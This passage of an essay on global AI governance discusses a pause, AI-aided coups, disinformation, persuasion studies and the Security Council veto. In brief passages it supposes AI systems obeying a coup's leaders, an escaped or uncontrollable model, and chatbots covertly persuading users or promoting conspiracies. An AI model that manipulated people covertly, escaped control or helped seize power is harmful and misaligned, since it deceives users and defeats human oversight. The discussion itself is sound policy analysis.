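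Lafont is right that the number of deaths cannot justify the split. Her argument is strongest where one identifiable rule keeps people from getting a remedy, as with the AIDS drugs. It is weaker for poverty in general, which has many causes that governments reasonably want to address in different ways. She limits her claim to economic rules that demonstrably cause massive violations of human rights, and does not ask the organization to make the world more equal for its own sake.

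Lafont's argument makes it harder to justify special treatment for AI. She cites an estimate that about 18 million people a year die early from conditions that doctors could easily cure. If a world organization has a duty to prevent an unlikely AI catastrophe but leaves the prevention of those deaths to bargaining, it needs a better reason than the size of the catastrophe.

The argument also applies to the pause, an international rule that would keep medicines from dying patients. The patients would have done nothing to deserve it and could not defend themselves, and the body that made the rule could lift it. Supporters could fairly say that the pause, unlike a patent, is meant to save lives, but they would still owe the patients a justification as a matter of justice and could not dismiss their deaths as an economic side effect.

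### Scheuerman on governing without a government

A national government that ordered a pause could tax the companies and citizens whom the pause protected and spend the money on existing drugs for the patients who lost out. A minimal world organization could also impose a pause, but it cannot tax anyone, so it could not spread the burden in this way.

The political scientist William Scheuerman has doubted since 2008 that Habermas's scheme can work without more government than Habermas allows. In *Some Skepticism About World Government-Skepticism*, Scheuerman (2018) thinks that "enhanced global stateness", meaning more of a state's powers at the global level, deserves consideration, though he does not claim to know whether future generations will manage to create a world government. Ulaş, in *Doing things by halves*, also criticizes designs that fall between separate states and a world state.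 He argues that some of them are world states under another name, while others make real concessions to present-day politics, which ironically makes them less feasible.

Enforcing an AI pause would severely strain Habermas's design. The organization would have to find hidden data centres, get inspectors into them and act against a great power that cheated. It would have to borrow the means from member states, and the best-equipped members would be the most likely to cheat.

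Habermas would reply that law can change governments even when nobody can force them. He suggests that new legal rules can work like self-fulfilling prophecies. Political elites adopt them before most people believe in them, and officials and citizens come to accept them through use. His example, again, is the European Union. Governments may well come to accept limits on AI this way one day, but the process takes decades, and a one-year pause would have to work at once. The EU also has a budget, a court and an elected parliament, so its success supports Scheuerman at least as much as Habermas.

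Scheuerman's doubt matters less for modest measures, such as collecting incident reports, which a world organization could do with a small staff and willing members. An organization that asks some people to make large sacrifices for others needs powers and legitimacy closer to a state's.

### Nagel on justice and sovereignty

The American philosopher Thomas Nagel would question whether the patients have a claim of *justice* against people in other countries. His paper *The Problem of Global Justice* (2005) ties socio-economic justice, meaning fair shares of income and opportunity, to shared sovereignty. In his view, a state owes its citizens a justification for the inequalities its laws produce because it forces those laws on them and claims to act in their name. People in different countries must respect one another's basic human rights and should help those in desperate need, but they need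 not make their shares fair. *Extra Rempublicam Nulla Justitia?*, a reply by Joshua Cohen and Charles Sabel, sums up Nagel's thesis as the claim that there is no justice outside the state.

Nagel's view supports Habermas's short list for a different reason. Protecting people everywhere from mass death would be a humanitarian duty, but sharing the profits of AI would not be a duty of justice until the people concerned shared a government. On this view, a world organization could work to prevent catastrophe without first deciding whether Kenya gets a fair share of the gains from AI.

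Preventing catastrophe becomes harder to separate from choosing values once the organization gives orders. A body that could stop AI research everywhere would have some of the power that, for Nagel, makes a state answerable for fairness. He might reply that it would command governments rather than individuals and would not act in the name of a world citizenry. Walton (2009), in *Justice, authority, and the world order*, accepts for the sake of argument that justice depends on political authority, yet concludes that institutions like the World Trade Organization already have enough authority to be judged by standards of justice. If that is true of a body that administers trade rules, it would surely be true of one that could halt a major technology. The organization would face stronger demands for fairness as it became more effective at preventing catastrophe.

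Nagel expected global justice, if it ever comes, to follow the creation of unjust global institutions that suit the most powerful states, because people can demand fairness only from a power that exists. An AI regime designed by the United States and China could be such an institution, and other countries might reform it later. Relying on later reform would be risky, because a body that controlled access to frontier AI might be much better than past institutions at resisting it.

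Habermas sees nothing in the nature of society that prevents solidarity from growing beyond national borders, and he points out that nationalism once created it among strangers. But he thinks it has not yet grown enough to support redistribution, so for now he recommends much the same division of labour as Nagel.

### Three lines, tested on the pause

One way to draw the line is by severity, for instance by how many people a danger could kill. If the threshold were 100 million, the catastrophe would qualify and the delayed medicines would not. The organization would then have reason to order the pause regardless of the harm to patients, because their deaths would fall outside its mandate. This would give catastrophe extra weight without any argument for doing so. If the threshold were 1 million, both dangers would qualify, and the threshold would not settle how to weigh the catastrophe against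 the medicines. Officials would have to make that choice themselves, which a minimal organization was meant to avoid.

Separating aims from means looks more promising. The organization would set the outcome, and each people would choose how to reach it. This works well for biological weapons, because the outcome is that nobody makes any, and governments can pursue it through criminal law, licensing or supervision of laboratories. In the illustration, however, people disagree about the outcome itself. If only a pause would bring the risk down to 0.5%, an organization that sets that limit has chosen the pause, while one that accepts 1% has chosen to carry on.

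The line does help when countries can reach the same level of safety in different ways. One country might pause, a second might allow only models that had passed demanding tests, and a third might confine development to a few secure sites. Yet all of them would contribute to a single worldwide risk, so somebody would have to decide how much of it each country may cause. Governments would then negotiate quotas, much as they do over carbon, and would again argue about who may keep building.

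The third way is procedural, with the organization acting only on what everyone accepts. Habermas's moral philosophy offers some support for this. Humanistische Union, a German civil liberties organization, quotes his 1992 principle that norms are valid exactly when everyone possibly affected could agree to them in rational discussion. Under this rule the organization would never impose one side's ranking of goods on the other, but it could not order the pause, because the expected-value reasoner and many of the patients would refuse.

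But carrying on would also force people who wanted the pause to live with a 1% chance of catastrophe that they never accepted. If restraint needs everyone's consent, anyone who wants to go ahead can block a pause, whereas if risk needs it, a single cautious country can stop all the others. The rule that all must accept a measure doesn't determine whether restraint or risk needs consent, and people will choose according to which they fear more.

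Habermas's principle also concerns what people *could* agree to after a fair discussion, which may not be what governments actually accept. The difference matters because one ruler who wanted a plague weapon should not be able to block a ban. But if the organization may overrule unreasonable objections, it has to judge which ones are unreasonable, and it could abuse that power.

Procedure still works better than severity or the separation of aim and means, because it at least identifies measures that people with different rankings would support. If the pause delayed medicines that would have saved only 3 million people, the expected-value reasoner and the person who gives catastrophe extra weight would both accept it, though some patients would not. If companies could achieve the same gain in safety by sharing incident reports, without delaying any medicine, the patients would have no reason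 to object either. A minimal organization that kept to such measures could enforce prohibitions and require precautions that impose little burden. It would have to leave a burdensome pause to negotiations between governments, even if nothing else worked.

### Seizing power and holding it

AI might allow a small group to take over a country. The leaders of a coup normally need soldiers to obey them and officials to keep working, and coups often fail because too many people refuse. AI systems that did this work might not refuse. Humans would still be in charge after such a takeover, so it would not be a loss of *human* control, but nearly everyone outside the group would lose whatever control they had.

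A world organization can oppose the seizure of power without prescribing who should hold it. The African Union suspends members after coups, although its members include both elected governments and the absolute monarchy of Eswatini. The UN Security Council has occasionally gone further. In 1994 it authorized force to restore Haiti's elected president, whom the army had overthrown, but it stressed that the situation was unique.

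A comparable rule for AI might forbid anyone to use it to take power that the country's constitution does not give them. A king and a parliament could both support that. The rule favours whoever already holds power, including people who took it in a coup a generation ago, so it is not perfectly neutral. It would still leave each country free to change its form of government by its own procedures.

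The hard case is a ruler who already holds power lawfully and uses AI to make himself impossible to remove. Habermas's argument about economic deregulation seems to apply here. He says that a democratic decision destroys its own basis if it leaves later citizens with no democratic means of reversing it. By the same reasoning, voters who handed permanent power to an AI-supported government would be taking the choice away from their children.

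That should persuade people who already believe that citizens must be able to remove their rulers. Rawls's "decent" peoples, who may do without elections, don't believe this, and a world organization that enforced such a requirement would be prescribing a form of government to them. A minimal organization could act if the ruler used AI for mass persecution or to dominate other countries. Otherwise, it would have to leave removing him to his own people, even though AI might have left them no way to do it.

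## Are AI disinformation and election interference security matters?

Some AI disinformation is a security matter for a minimal world organization, but most is not. The organization could act against calls for mass killing and against forgeries that might start a war, because peoples with very different values already reject both. It should leave ordinary political lying and most election interference to the countries where they happen.

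Speech is the hardest case for any attempt to separate security from values. A ban on dangerous falsehoods may give a government a great deal of power over its critics, which a ban on nerve gas does not. Governments also disagree about what they are trying to protect.

### Cybersecurity and information security

Western governments usually talk about cybersecurity, which means protecting computer systems and data from people who would break into, disrupt or destroy them. Russia and some other governments prefer the term "information security". Security Council Report explains that this term covers both the systems and the content people send through them, including attempts to shape public opinion or affect political outcomes.

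Both ideas cover hackers deleting a country's electoral roll, but only information security covers a foreign website accusing the country's president of theft, and it may do so whether or not the accusation is true.

Russia has long wanted a treaty that treats disinformation broadly as a threat to international peace. An early draft, the *Convention on International Information Security*, lists disinformation that erodes "traditional cultural, moral, ethical, and aesthetic values" among the main threats. In January 2015 Russia, China and four Central Asian states sent the UN a revised code of conduct (United Nations, *Letter dated 9 January 2015*, 2015). The code was voluntary, but McKune thought it raised significant human rights concerns (*An Analysis of the International Code of Conduct for Information Security*, 2015). In May 2023 Russia submitted a new treaty concept, co-sponsored by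 Belarus, North Korea, Nicaragua and Syria (Russian Foreign Ministry, *Press-release on the Concept of the UN Convention on International Information Security*, 2023).

The Russian Federation's *Updated Concept of the Convention of the United Nations* lists as a threat any information, true or false, that harms a state's socio-political foundations or its "spiritual, moral and cultural environment". A newspaper that proves ministers took bribes could be harming the first, and a campaign for gay rights could be harming the second. The clause also mentions a threat to citizens' lives and safety, so a strict reader could insist that the information must do both kinds of harm. But the same text gives each state the right to manage its "information and cultural space" under its own laws, so the government that the newspaper exposed would decide whether the report was a threat.

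The Russian text also protects free expression, subject to restrictions for the sake of national security, public order, health or morals. The UN's main treaty on civil and political rights permits restrictions on the same grounds but requires them to be necessary, while the Russian text requires only that they accord with legislation.

The United States raised the opposite danger at the Council's first meeting on AI, in July 2023, when it said that no member state should use AI to "censor, constrain, repress or disempower people", according to Reuters' *UN Security Council meets for first time on AI risks* (2023). AI makes censorship much easier because software can read every post in a country in place of officials. If the Council condemned "AI disinformation" without defining it, a government could cite the resolution to justify such censorship.

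Cybersecurity, though, is too narrow to cover everything that matters. A radio station helped to organize the Rwandan genocide through its broadcasts, which involved no breach of computer security.

### The informal meeting of December 2023

On December 19, 2023, Albania and the United Arab Emirates hosted an informal meeting for Council members on AI, hate speech, disinformation and misinformation (false information that people spread without meaning to deceive). Their concept note, *Artificial Intelligence* (2023), warned that AI could intensify conflicts by spreading hate speech and distorting public information, including what people believe the laws of war require. It added that malicious actors could use AI to interfere in elections.

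In the note, the hosts asked members how to combat the AI-enabled spread of "intolerant ideology", incitement and disinformation in armed conflict. Almost any government could describe its opponents' ideas that way, though the hosts did ask for measures consistent with international law. According to Security Council Report's *Arria-formula Meeting on “Artificial Intelligence”* (2023), a preview published that day, a key issue for some members was how to deal with falsehoods and hate speech while protecting freedom of expression.

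Albania told the meeting that such content could break social cohesion or foment violence that might affect peace and security (Albanian government, 2023). That is a reason for the Council to be involved. The UAE's Omran Sharaf, who co-chaired, emphasized respect for differences, so that AI could develop in the proper national or regional context (Aletihad, *Omran Sharaf participates in UNSC Arria-formula meeting on impact of AI*, 2023). His point is a reason for the Council to limit its involvement.

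The Council came closest to an agreed position in resolution 2686, which it had adopted that June. In it, the Council recognized that hate speech and extremism can help start conflicts and make them worse, and urged states to condemn such speech and extremism publicly in a way that respects freedom of expression. Condemning hate speech does not require the Council to rule on which political claims are true.

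The language of information security has since appeared in the Council's discussions of AI. At another informal meeting, in April 2025, one member opposed using AI to interfere in other states' internal affairs, social systems or social order, according to Security Council Report's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025). This wording might cover a foreign chatbot that answers questions about religious freedom.

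### How well AI persuades people

The case for treating AI disinformation as a grave danger depends partly on how much AI can change people's minds. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested this in four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 text conversations. In three of them, participants rated their agreement with a British policy position from 0 to 100, discussed it for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. The researchers did not tell them whether their partner was a human or an AI.

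The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, had paid time to research them and could win up to £1,000. They moved opinion by 8.3 points compared with a control group that discussed a neutral topic. AI moved it by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. AI also beat professional canvassers by 5.9 points. In the fourth experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Canvassers raised the average donation by about 7 pence and AI by 21.

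AI seems to persuade people better than the debaters did because it writes more and responds faster. Its replies averaged 294 words and appeared almost at once, while the debaters' replies averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers held AI to the debaters' length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. Persuasion increased with the number of checkable claims in a conversation, and inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones.

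When the researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders no longer had any detectable effect.

In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested something closer to covert propaganda. They randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups for eight weeks. The first group used a chatbot that quietly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. The second used an ordinary chatbot, and the third used an ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation. The eight weeks of covert argument shifted views by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, while the single open conversation shifted them by 21 points.

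The most likely explanation for this gap is that a chatbot can make a strong case to someone who is willing to discuss a policy, but it cannot make anyone pay attention. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies.

Neither study measured how anyone voted. In a campaign, people hear from both sides and have old party loyalties, and Hackenburg and colleagues note that AI's effects on attitudes and on behaviour can be uncorrelated. The 1-point result also doesn't prove that elections are safe, because neither experiment tested forged videos, thousands of fake accounts or lies about where to vote, any of which a covert campaign might use.

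PsyPost's *AI can change political opinions* reports that in American trials, a conversation of about six minutes with an AI moved support for a presidential candidate by nearly four points on a 100-point scale. But all the participants knew they were talking to an AI, and AIhub's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (2026) reports that it is hard to get people to engage with a chatbot at all. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) finds no evidence that these laboratory effects have appeared in the real world. That is somewhat reassuring, although a successful covert operation might leave very little evidence.

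So the studies do not show that AI persuasion in general is a grave harm, but particular uses of it could be. Four cases illustrate which uses meet the four conditions for a security matter.

### Incitement to mass killing

In 1994 the Rwandan station Radio-Télévision Libre des Mille Collines urged Hutu listeners to kill Tutsi, and sometimes broadcast the names and hiding places of victims. The economist David Yanagizawa-Drott estimated that its broadcasts accounted for about a tenth of participation in the violence. With AI, a militia could send each listener a separate message in the local dialect and in the cloned voice of someone they trust.

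Such incitement meets the first condition because mass killing is a gross violation of human rights wherever it happens, and some two million Rwandans also fled abroad. It also meets the second, because a government that supports the killers will not stop the incitement.

The shared prohibition is unusually clear. The Genocide Convention of 1948 makes direct and public incitement to genocide a crime, whether or not anyone acts on it. The UN tribunal for Rwanda convicted one of the station's founders, Ferdinand Nahimana, of it. In 2007 its appeals judges upheld that conviction only for broadcasts after April 6, 1994. They agreed that earlier broadcasts had stirred up ethnic hatred, but found that prosecutors had not proved that those broadcasts directly called for genocide. The judges drew this line by asking what the broadcasters were telling people to do, without ruling on Rwandan politics.

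The fourth condition, that common measures could help, is harder to meet, but it may still be possible. In May 1994 American officials rejected a proposal to jam the station, which they thought would be expensive, ineffective and legally doubtful. Elsewhere the Council has acted at an earlier stage. In 2004 it provided for travel bans and asset freezes against people who publicly incited hatred and violence in Côte d'Ivoire, and in 2006 it imposed them on the militia leader Charles Blé Goudé. It could impose the same sanctions on someone who used AI to incite hatred and violence.

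### A fake video that could start a war

In December 2016 Pakistan's defence minister read a false news story in which Israel threatened his country with nuclear attack. He reminded Israel on Twitter that Pakistan was a nuclear power too. The incident did not escalate. A convincing AI-made video of an enemy's president announcing a missile strike could be more dangerous if officials saw it during a border crisis and had only minutes to respond.

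The harm could be enormous, and neither government could stop a third party abroad from making the video. Previous attempts to prohibit false broadcasts and war propaganda had mixed results because they were too broad. A 1936 treaty on broadcasting required its members to stop false transmissions likely to harm international understanding if the broadcaster knew or should have known they were false. The United States never joined it. The UN treaty on civil and political rights requires governments to ban propaganda for war, but the United States and several other democracies entered reservations to protect free speech.

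A much narrower ban, on forging a leader's words or orders to provoke an attack, should be easier to accept, because no religion or political philosophy depends on being allowed to do this. Armies would want an exception for deceiving an enemy in a war already under way, which the laws of war generally permit.

Common measures could help. The directory of contacts for cyber incidents exists partly to reduce misperception, and governments could use it to check a suspicious video. The Council could also ask both sides to wait for confirmation. Somebody would have to judge whether the video was authentic, but that is a factual question they could answer without deciding which country is right about the border.

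### Covert foreign interference in a vote

Călin Georgescu, a little-known nationalist who declared no campaign spending, won the first round of Romania's presidential election in November 2024 with about 23% of the vote. Declassified Romanian intelligence documents described coordinated TikTok accounts, undeclared payments to promote him and tens of thousands of cyberattacks on election systems. They suggested that a foreign state was involved, and suspicion fell on Russia, which denied interfering. On December 6, two days before the run-off, the Constitutional Court annulled the entire election, citing undeclared funding and the non-transparent use of digital technologies and AI.

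Parts of this account soon looked less certain. One TikTok campaign had helped Georgescu, and the Romanian news site Snoop reported that tax investigators had traced its funding to the National Liberals, a party in the governing coalition. In January 2025 the Venice Commission, which advises European governments on constitutional law, warned courts against annulling elections on the basis of classified intelligence alone.

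Such cases fall under the principle of non-intervention, which forbids states to interfere in one another's internal affairs. In a 1986 case about American support for rebels in Nicaragua, the International Court of Justice explained that the principle covers intervention that uses coercion and concerns something a state may decide freely, such as its political system. UN members have repeatedly affirmed that the principle applies in cyberspace.

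Changing the vote count would be coercive, because it takes the decision away from the voters. In 2018 the British attorney general, Jeremy Wright, gave hacking to alter an election result as an example of unlawful intervention. Paying people to praise a candidate is different, since voters can still ignore them. Some lawyers argue that large-scale covert deception also takes away voters' free choice, but states have not settled this. If states adopted that view, they would need to distinguish a hidden campaign from a foreign broadcaster that openly supports one side.

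Romania's case does not meet the first two conditions. Nobody died, and the country dealt with the problem itself by holding a new election in May 2025, while the European Commission investigated TikTok. A country with weaker courts might not have managed this. The case only partly meets the third condition. Nearly every government condemns interference, and Russia's treaty concept would forbid it, but governments seem to object mainly when they are the target. The political scientist Dov Levin counted 117 attempts by the United States and the Soviet Union or Russia to influence foreign elections between 1946 and 2000.

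Interference could still become a security matter if it threatened to cause serious violence. More than 1,000 people died after Kenya's disputed election of December 2007. If a foreign government falsified the results in a country that close to conflict, the Council would have good reason to investigate and demand that the government stop. The Council would be responding to the danger of violence, not enforcing a general right to undistorted elections.

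### False political speech at home

A candidate who publishes an AI-made video of her rival accepting a bribe may ruin his career and win an election she should have lost. According to Xinhua, António Guterres told the Council in November 2026 that AI-driven falsehoods had already fuelled polarization and weakened trust in institutions. Such videos would surely worsen both problems.

This case fails all four conditions. The harm is real but usually stays within one country, whose courts can punish defamation or fraud. Peoples share no prohibition on political lying. Even if they agree that the video is fake, they may disagree about whether the candidate should go to prison, pay damages or only risk losing votes, because they rank free speech, honour and public order differently. Sanctions would also do little to make politicians honest.

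A world body with authority over domestic falsehoods would also have to decide what is true in disputes where its member governments have a stake. Even the broad version of human security would not authorize that. But domestic speech that calls for mass killing falls under the first case, whoever the speaker is.

### Rules on conduct instead of truth

A minimal organization could avoid many disputes about truth by forbidding certain conduct between states. For example, it could support rules against impersonating another country's leaders, running secret networks of accounts that pose as its citizens, or tampering with its voting systems. Investigators would ask who made the accounts and whether the makers hid their role. The rule would cover a secret network even if it posted only true stories, but it would not cover an exile who openly published false stories about her former government.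 Binding measures would still have to meet the four conditions, so not every breach would justify them.

A rule requiring AI models to provide only accurate information might reduce false beliefs more directly. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had 3,996 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with an AI, as reported in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*. The AI could substantially increase or reduce belief in the theory, but it became far less effective at promoting conspiracies when the researchers told it to provide only accurate information. A company can reasonably give its own model that instruction, but if the Council imposed it on every model, somebody would have to decide what counted as accurate about Taiwan, Kashmir or the war in Ukraine.

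Rules on conduct have limits too. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that research has not found that labelling messages as AI-generated makes them less persuasive, so disclosing the source would not remove AI's advantage. The rule against incitement also requires judges to interpret what a speaker meant, even if they need not decide whether the statement was true.

The greatest risk is that governments would use a rule against covert foreign influence to silence domestic critics. Russia began requiring some organizations to register as "foreign agents" in 2012 and later applied the label to journalists and other individuals. A world organization should therefore demand public evidence that another state directed the conduct, and refuse to treat criticism as proof of foreign control. Intelligence agencies often cannot publish such evidence without exposing their sources, so some real interference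 would go unpunished.

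## Can a Council with vetoes and fifteen seats govern AI legitimately?

The Security Council could legitimately enforce a ban that nearly all governments already accept, such as the one on biological weapons, against a state that used AI to break it. It has a much weaker claim to set general limits on AI development, because the two countries that do most of it can veto any measure against themselves.

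Whether a danger belongs among a minimal organization's tasks is a separate question from whether this Council should deal with it. Courts should handle fraud, but a judge should not try a case against her own company. Someone could likewise think that a world organization should prevent AI catastrophe and still object to the five permanent members taking charge of that work. And even a perfectly fair Council should not regulate hiring software.

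### How the veto would work on AI

*A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) cites the UN scientific panel's estimate that the United States has roughly 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China 15%. Suppose a laboratory in California were training a model that other governments thought nobody could control, and Washington refused to intervene. Even if the other fourteen Council members voted to order a halt, the United States could veto the order. China could do the same for a laboratory in Shanghai.

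If the laboratory were in the United Arab Emirates, any of the five permanent members could block Council action by voting against it. A member that had sold the laboratory its chips might do so. The veto can therefore protect the permanent members' customers and allies as well as the members themselves.

The five permanent members might all support a general rule, modelled on resolution 1540, that required every state to supervise its AI developers. But any of the five that later broke the rule could veto the Council's response, so in practice the Council could enforce it only against the other 188 member states. A decision needs nine of the fifteen votes, so seven elected members could block such a rule together, but none could block it alone.

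The duty of a party to a dispute to abstain from voting does not solve this problem, because Article 27 applies it to decisions under Chapter VI and to the settlement of local disputes through regional organizations, but not to Chapter VII. Roosevelt, Churchill and Stalin deliberately exempted Chapter VII when they agreed on the voting rules at Yalta in February 1945. They accepted that the Council might discuss a great power's quarrels and recommend a settlement over its objection, but none of them would have joined an organization that could order sanctions or war against his own country.

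Council members have rarely applied even this limited duty to abstain since 1960. In February 2022 Russia vetoed a draft resolution deploring its invasion of Ukraine. Norway said that, in the spirit of the Charter, Russia should have abstained, but the veto stood.

### Who has a seat

The UN divides its members into five regional groups for elections. The populations below are approximate.

| Regional group | Member states | Share of world population | Council seats | Permanent seats |
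|---|---|---|---|---|
| Africa | 54 | 19% | 3 | 0 |
| Asia-Pacific | 54 | 57% | 3 | 1 (China) |
| Latin America and Caribbean | 33 | 8% | 2 | 0 |
| Eastern Europe | 23 | 4% | 2 | 1 (Russia) |
| Western Europe and others, including the United States | 29 | 12% | 5 | 3 (France, United Kingdom, United States) |

The permanent members make up 2.6% of the UN's member states and have about a quarter of the world's population, or less than 8% without China. India, the most populous country, has no permanent seat, and more than 50 states have never served on the Council.

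The Council represents the countries that build frontier AI much better than those that would only suffer if it failed. This has one advantage, since a limit on frontier models would achieve little without the United States and China, and both have permanent seats. But an engineered pathogen would also kill people in Nigeria and Bangladesh, whose governments would usually have no vote on how much risk to accept. According to the Stimson Center, Guyana and Somalia warned of "digital colonialism" during the Council's 2025 debate on AI.

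AI initiatives outside the UN are often even less representative than the Council. *Governing AI for Humanity*, a 2024 report by a UN advisory body, compared seven prominent ones and found that 118 countries belonged to none of them.

### Buchanan and Keohane's criteria

A body can be unrepresentative and still have some right to make rules. In *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions* (2006), the philosopher Allen Buchanan and the political scientist Robert Keohane argue that it is unreasonable to demand that a global institution be fully just or democratic, since people may badly need one before anyone can build it to that standard. They instead propose several criteria, and hold that the more of these an institution meets, and the better it meets them, the stronger its claim to legitimacy.

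Buchanan and Keohane look for the continuing consent of democratic states, because a dictator's consent is weak evidence of what his people want. Democracies remain in the UN and generally accept the Council's authority over war, though many want to change its membership. But accepting that authority does not amount to consenting to a new kind. For example, an Indian voter may accept an arms embargo on a country at war without agreeing to let the Council limit Indian laboratories.

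**Minimal moral acceptability** requires that an institution not persist in serious injustices, above all violations of basic human rights. The Council's sanctions on Iraq in the 1990s caused great hardship to civilians who had no control over their government. The Council has since preferred sanctions on particular people and goods. An order to cut a country off from computing services could cause similar hardship to civilians if the country's hospitals relied on those services.

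An institution should also provide a **comparative benefit**, meaning that no feasible alternative would do significantly better. The Council does well by this standard when sanctions are necessary, because no other body can order every state to impose them. It does badly on safety standards and incident reports, which a technical agency open to all countries could probably handle better.

**Institutional integrity** requires an institution's conduct to match its stated aims and procedures. Under Article 24 of the Charter, the Council acts on behalf of all UN members. If it closed a laboratory in Brazil for experiments that laboratories in Texas continued to run, Brazilians would have good reason not to believe that it acts on their behalf.

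**Transparency and accountability.** Outsiders need reliable information to judge whether an institution meets the other criteria, and some way to challenge its goals. Council members negotiate their texts in private. The Center on International Cooperation finds that the Council lacks structured access to technical expertise on AI and has no systematic way to use what other UN bodies learn about it. This would be the easiest failing to correct, since members could publish the evidence behind each decision and invite independent scientists to brief them regularly.

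By these criteria, the Council has a fairly strong claim to act against an AI-aided biological weapon. Nearly all states, including the permanent members, have renounced such weapons, and no other body could make sanctions compulsory. Its claim to decide who may train a powerful model is weak, because states have not agreed on any such limit and the Council could not apply one equally.

### The case for the veto

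One merit of the veto is that it keeps the great powers inside the organization. The United States never joined the League of Nations, and Japan and Germany announced in 1933 that they were leaving. All five permanent members are still in the UN. An AI regime without the United States and China would cover only about a tenth of the computing power in the panel's estimate.

The veto also stops the Council from starting a war it cannot control. If China had no veto and refused an order to close a data centre, the other members would have to back down or threaten a nuclear power, and a war between nuclear powers could kill more people than the AI accident they wanted to prevent.

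The veto helps keep the Council within its fixed remit, because any permanent member can stop it from turning a decision about one AI weapon into a general power over the technology. But a permanent member might also use the veto selectively, blocking a broad rule that would restrict its own companies while allowing an equally broad one that restricted only their competitors.

These are good reasons to let great powers block military action against themselves, but much weaker reasons to let them block an investigation. Sending scientists to examine an AI incident would be very unlikely to cause a world war, even if the host government resented it.

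The harm the veto does also depends on the danger. If a permanent member wants to stop an escaped AI system in one of its own laboratories, it can act without the Council. The veto matters when the government sides with the laboratory, perhaps because it fears losing a race. Inaction could then be catastrophic, and the government most responsible could block the only order that would bind it.

Enforcing a rule against only some states might seem better than enforcing it against none. Police who catch only half the burglars still make burglary rarer, and stopping one country's plague programme would make everyone safer even if the Council would never act against a permanent member.

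This reasoning fails for limits on training frontier models. If the Council restrained India and the Emirates but not the United States, training would continue where most of it already happens. The restricted countries would have a reason to hide their projects or move them to a permanent member's territory. Other governments might then know less about dangerous work than before the Council acted.

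### What the General Assembly can do

Each of the 193 member states has one vote in the General Assembly, and none has a veto. The Assembly can adopt the text of a treaty, create new bodies and set the UN's budget, but it cannot order a state to stop an AI project. Giving each state one vote also represents people unequally, since Tuvalu, with around 10,000 inhabitants, has the same vote as India.

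Removing the veto does not produce agreement on AI either. In late November 2026 an Assembly committee approved a Russian draft on AI governance by 79 votes to 57, with more than 40 abstentions. The draft was mild. According to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026), it endorsed the UN as a forum where governments could discuss how civilian AI might help development. The European Union still saw it as an attempt to influence a separate UN process before talks there had properly begun. Canada's objections were mainly procedural, and Zambia abstained because poorer countries had no secured funding to take part in the next round of talks. The Russian newspaper Kommersant reported that the full Assembly would consider the draft in December. If such a vote could bind states, 79 governments, about two-fifths of the membership, would set rules for everyone.

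When a veto blocks the Council, the Assembly can also act under its 1950 "Uniting for Peace" resolution. It can take up an apparent threat to the peace and recommend collective measures, but it can recommend force only after a breach of the peace or an act of aggression. Any nine Council members can call an emergency session of the Assembly, and the vote is procedural, so it cannot be vetoed. The Council called one two days after Russia's veto in February 2022, and on March 2 the Assembly deplored the invasion of Ukraine by 141 votes to 5, with 35 abstentions.

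In the Californian case, the Assembly could recommend that other countries stop supplying the laboratory with equipment. The recommendation might have a real effect if the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea followed it, because they make machines and components needed for advanced chips. But each would decide for itself, under American pressure, and the laboratory could meanwhile keep using the chips it had.

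Since April 2022 the Assembly has also had to debate any veto within ten working days, unless it is already meeting in emergency session on the same situation. The vetoing member may speak first but does not have to justify itself. A government that used its veto to shield an AI company would at least face public questions from the countries it had put at risk. The debate cannot overturn the veto, and some governments will accept the embarrassment.

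### The scientific panel and the Global Dialogue

In August 2025, without a vote, the UN General Assembly set up the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) gives the panel 40 members, who serve in a personal capacity for three years. No more than two may share a nationality or an employer, and all must disclose conflicts of interest. The panel reviews existing research in an annual report that must be relevant to policy but "non-prescriptive". The Dialogue is a yearly meeting of up to two days at which governments, companies and others discuss cooperation.

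The consensus ended in February 2026, when the United States asked for a recorded vote on the Assembly's appointment of the panel's members. The UN's account of the meeting lists 117 votes in favour and two against, from the United States and Paraguay, with Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining. Ukraine supported the panel but objected to the Russian nominee, who it said managed a leading state-owned bank. Russia and China voted in favour, as did American allies in Europe and Asia, according to The Pioneer's *UN panel on impact of artificial intelligence*.

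The American delegate called the panel and the Dialogue a "significant overreach" and told the UN to concentrate on its core missions of peace and security, human rights and humanitarian assistance. That list is close to Habermas's, but the argument is weak against a panel that can only review evidence. Habermas readily allows experts to exchange information outside the world organization's binding powers. And if AI could cause a catastrophe on the scale of a war, studying the danger is part of the peace and security mission the delegate named.

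Tanner and colleagues report that the panel's co-chairs declined in July to recommend policies because doing so would politicize its evidence. This makes the panel more useful to a Council whose members distrust one another, since they could accept its account of an incident without accepting anyone's remedy. It also leaves governments to decide how much risk to accept.

The first full session of the Dialogue took place in Geneva on July 6 and 7, 2026. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* counts delegations from 163 countries, far more than the Council seats. But wide participation does not make preventing catastrophe a priority. Tanner and colleagues report that in the consultations beforehand, governments were the only group to put capacity-building (helping countries develop and manage AI) first, while most other groups put safety first. According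 to CADE's *Civil society read‑out report on inaugural United Nations Global Dialogue*, civil society groups asked the co-chairs to include red lines in their summary, among them a prohibition on AI that enhances chemical, biological or nuclear threats. The four areas of convergence in the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* cover AI's promise for development, the gaps between countries, human rights and the need for cooperation, but include no such prohibition.

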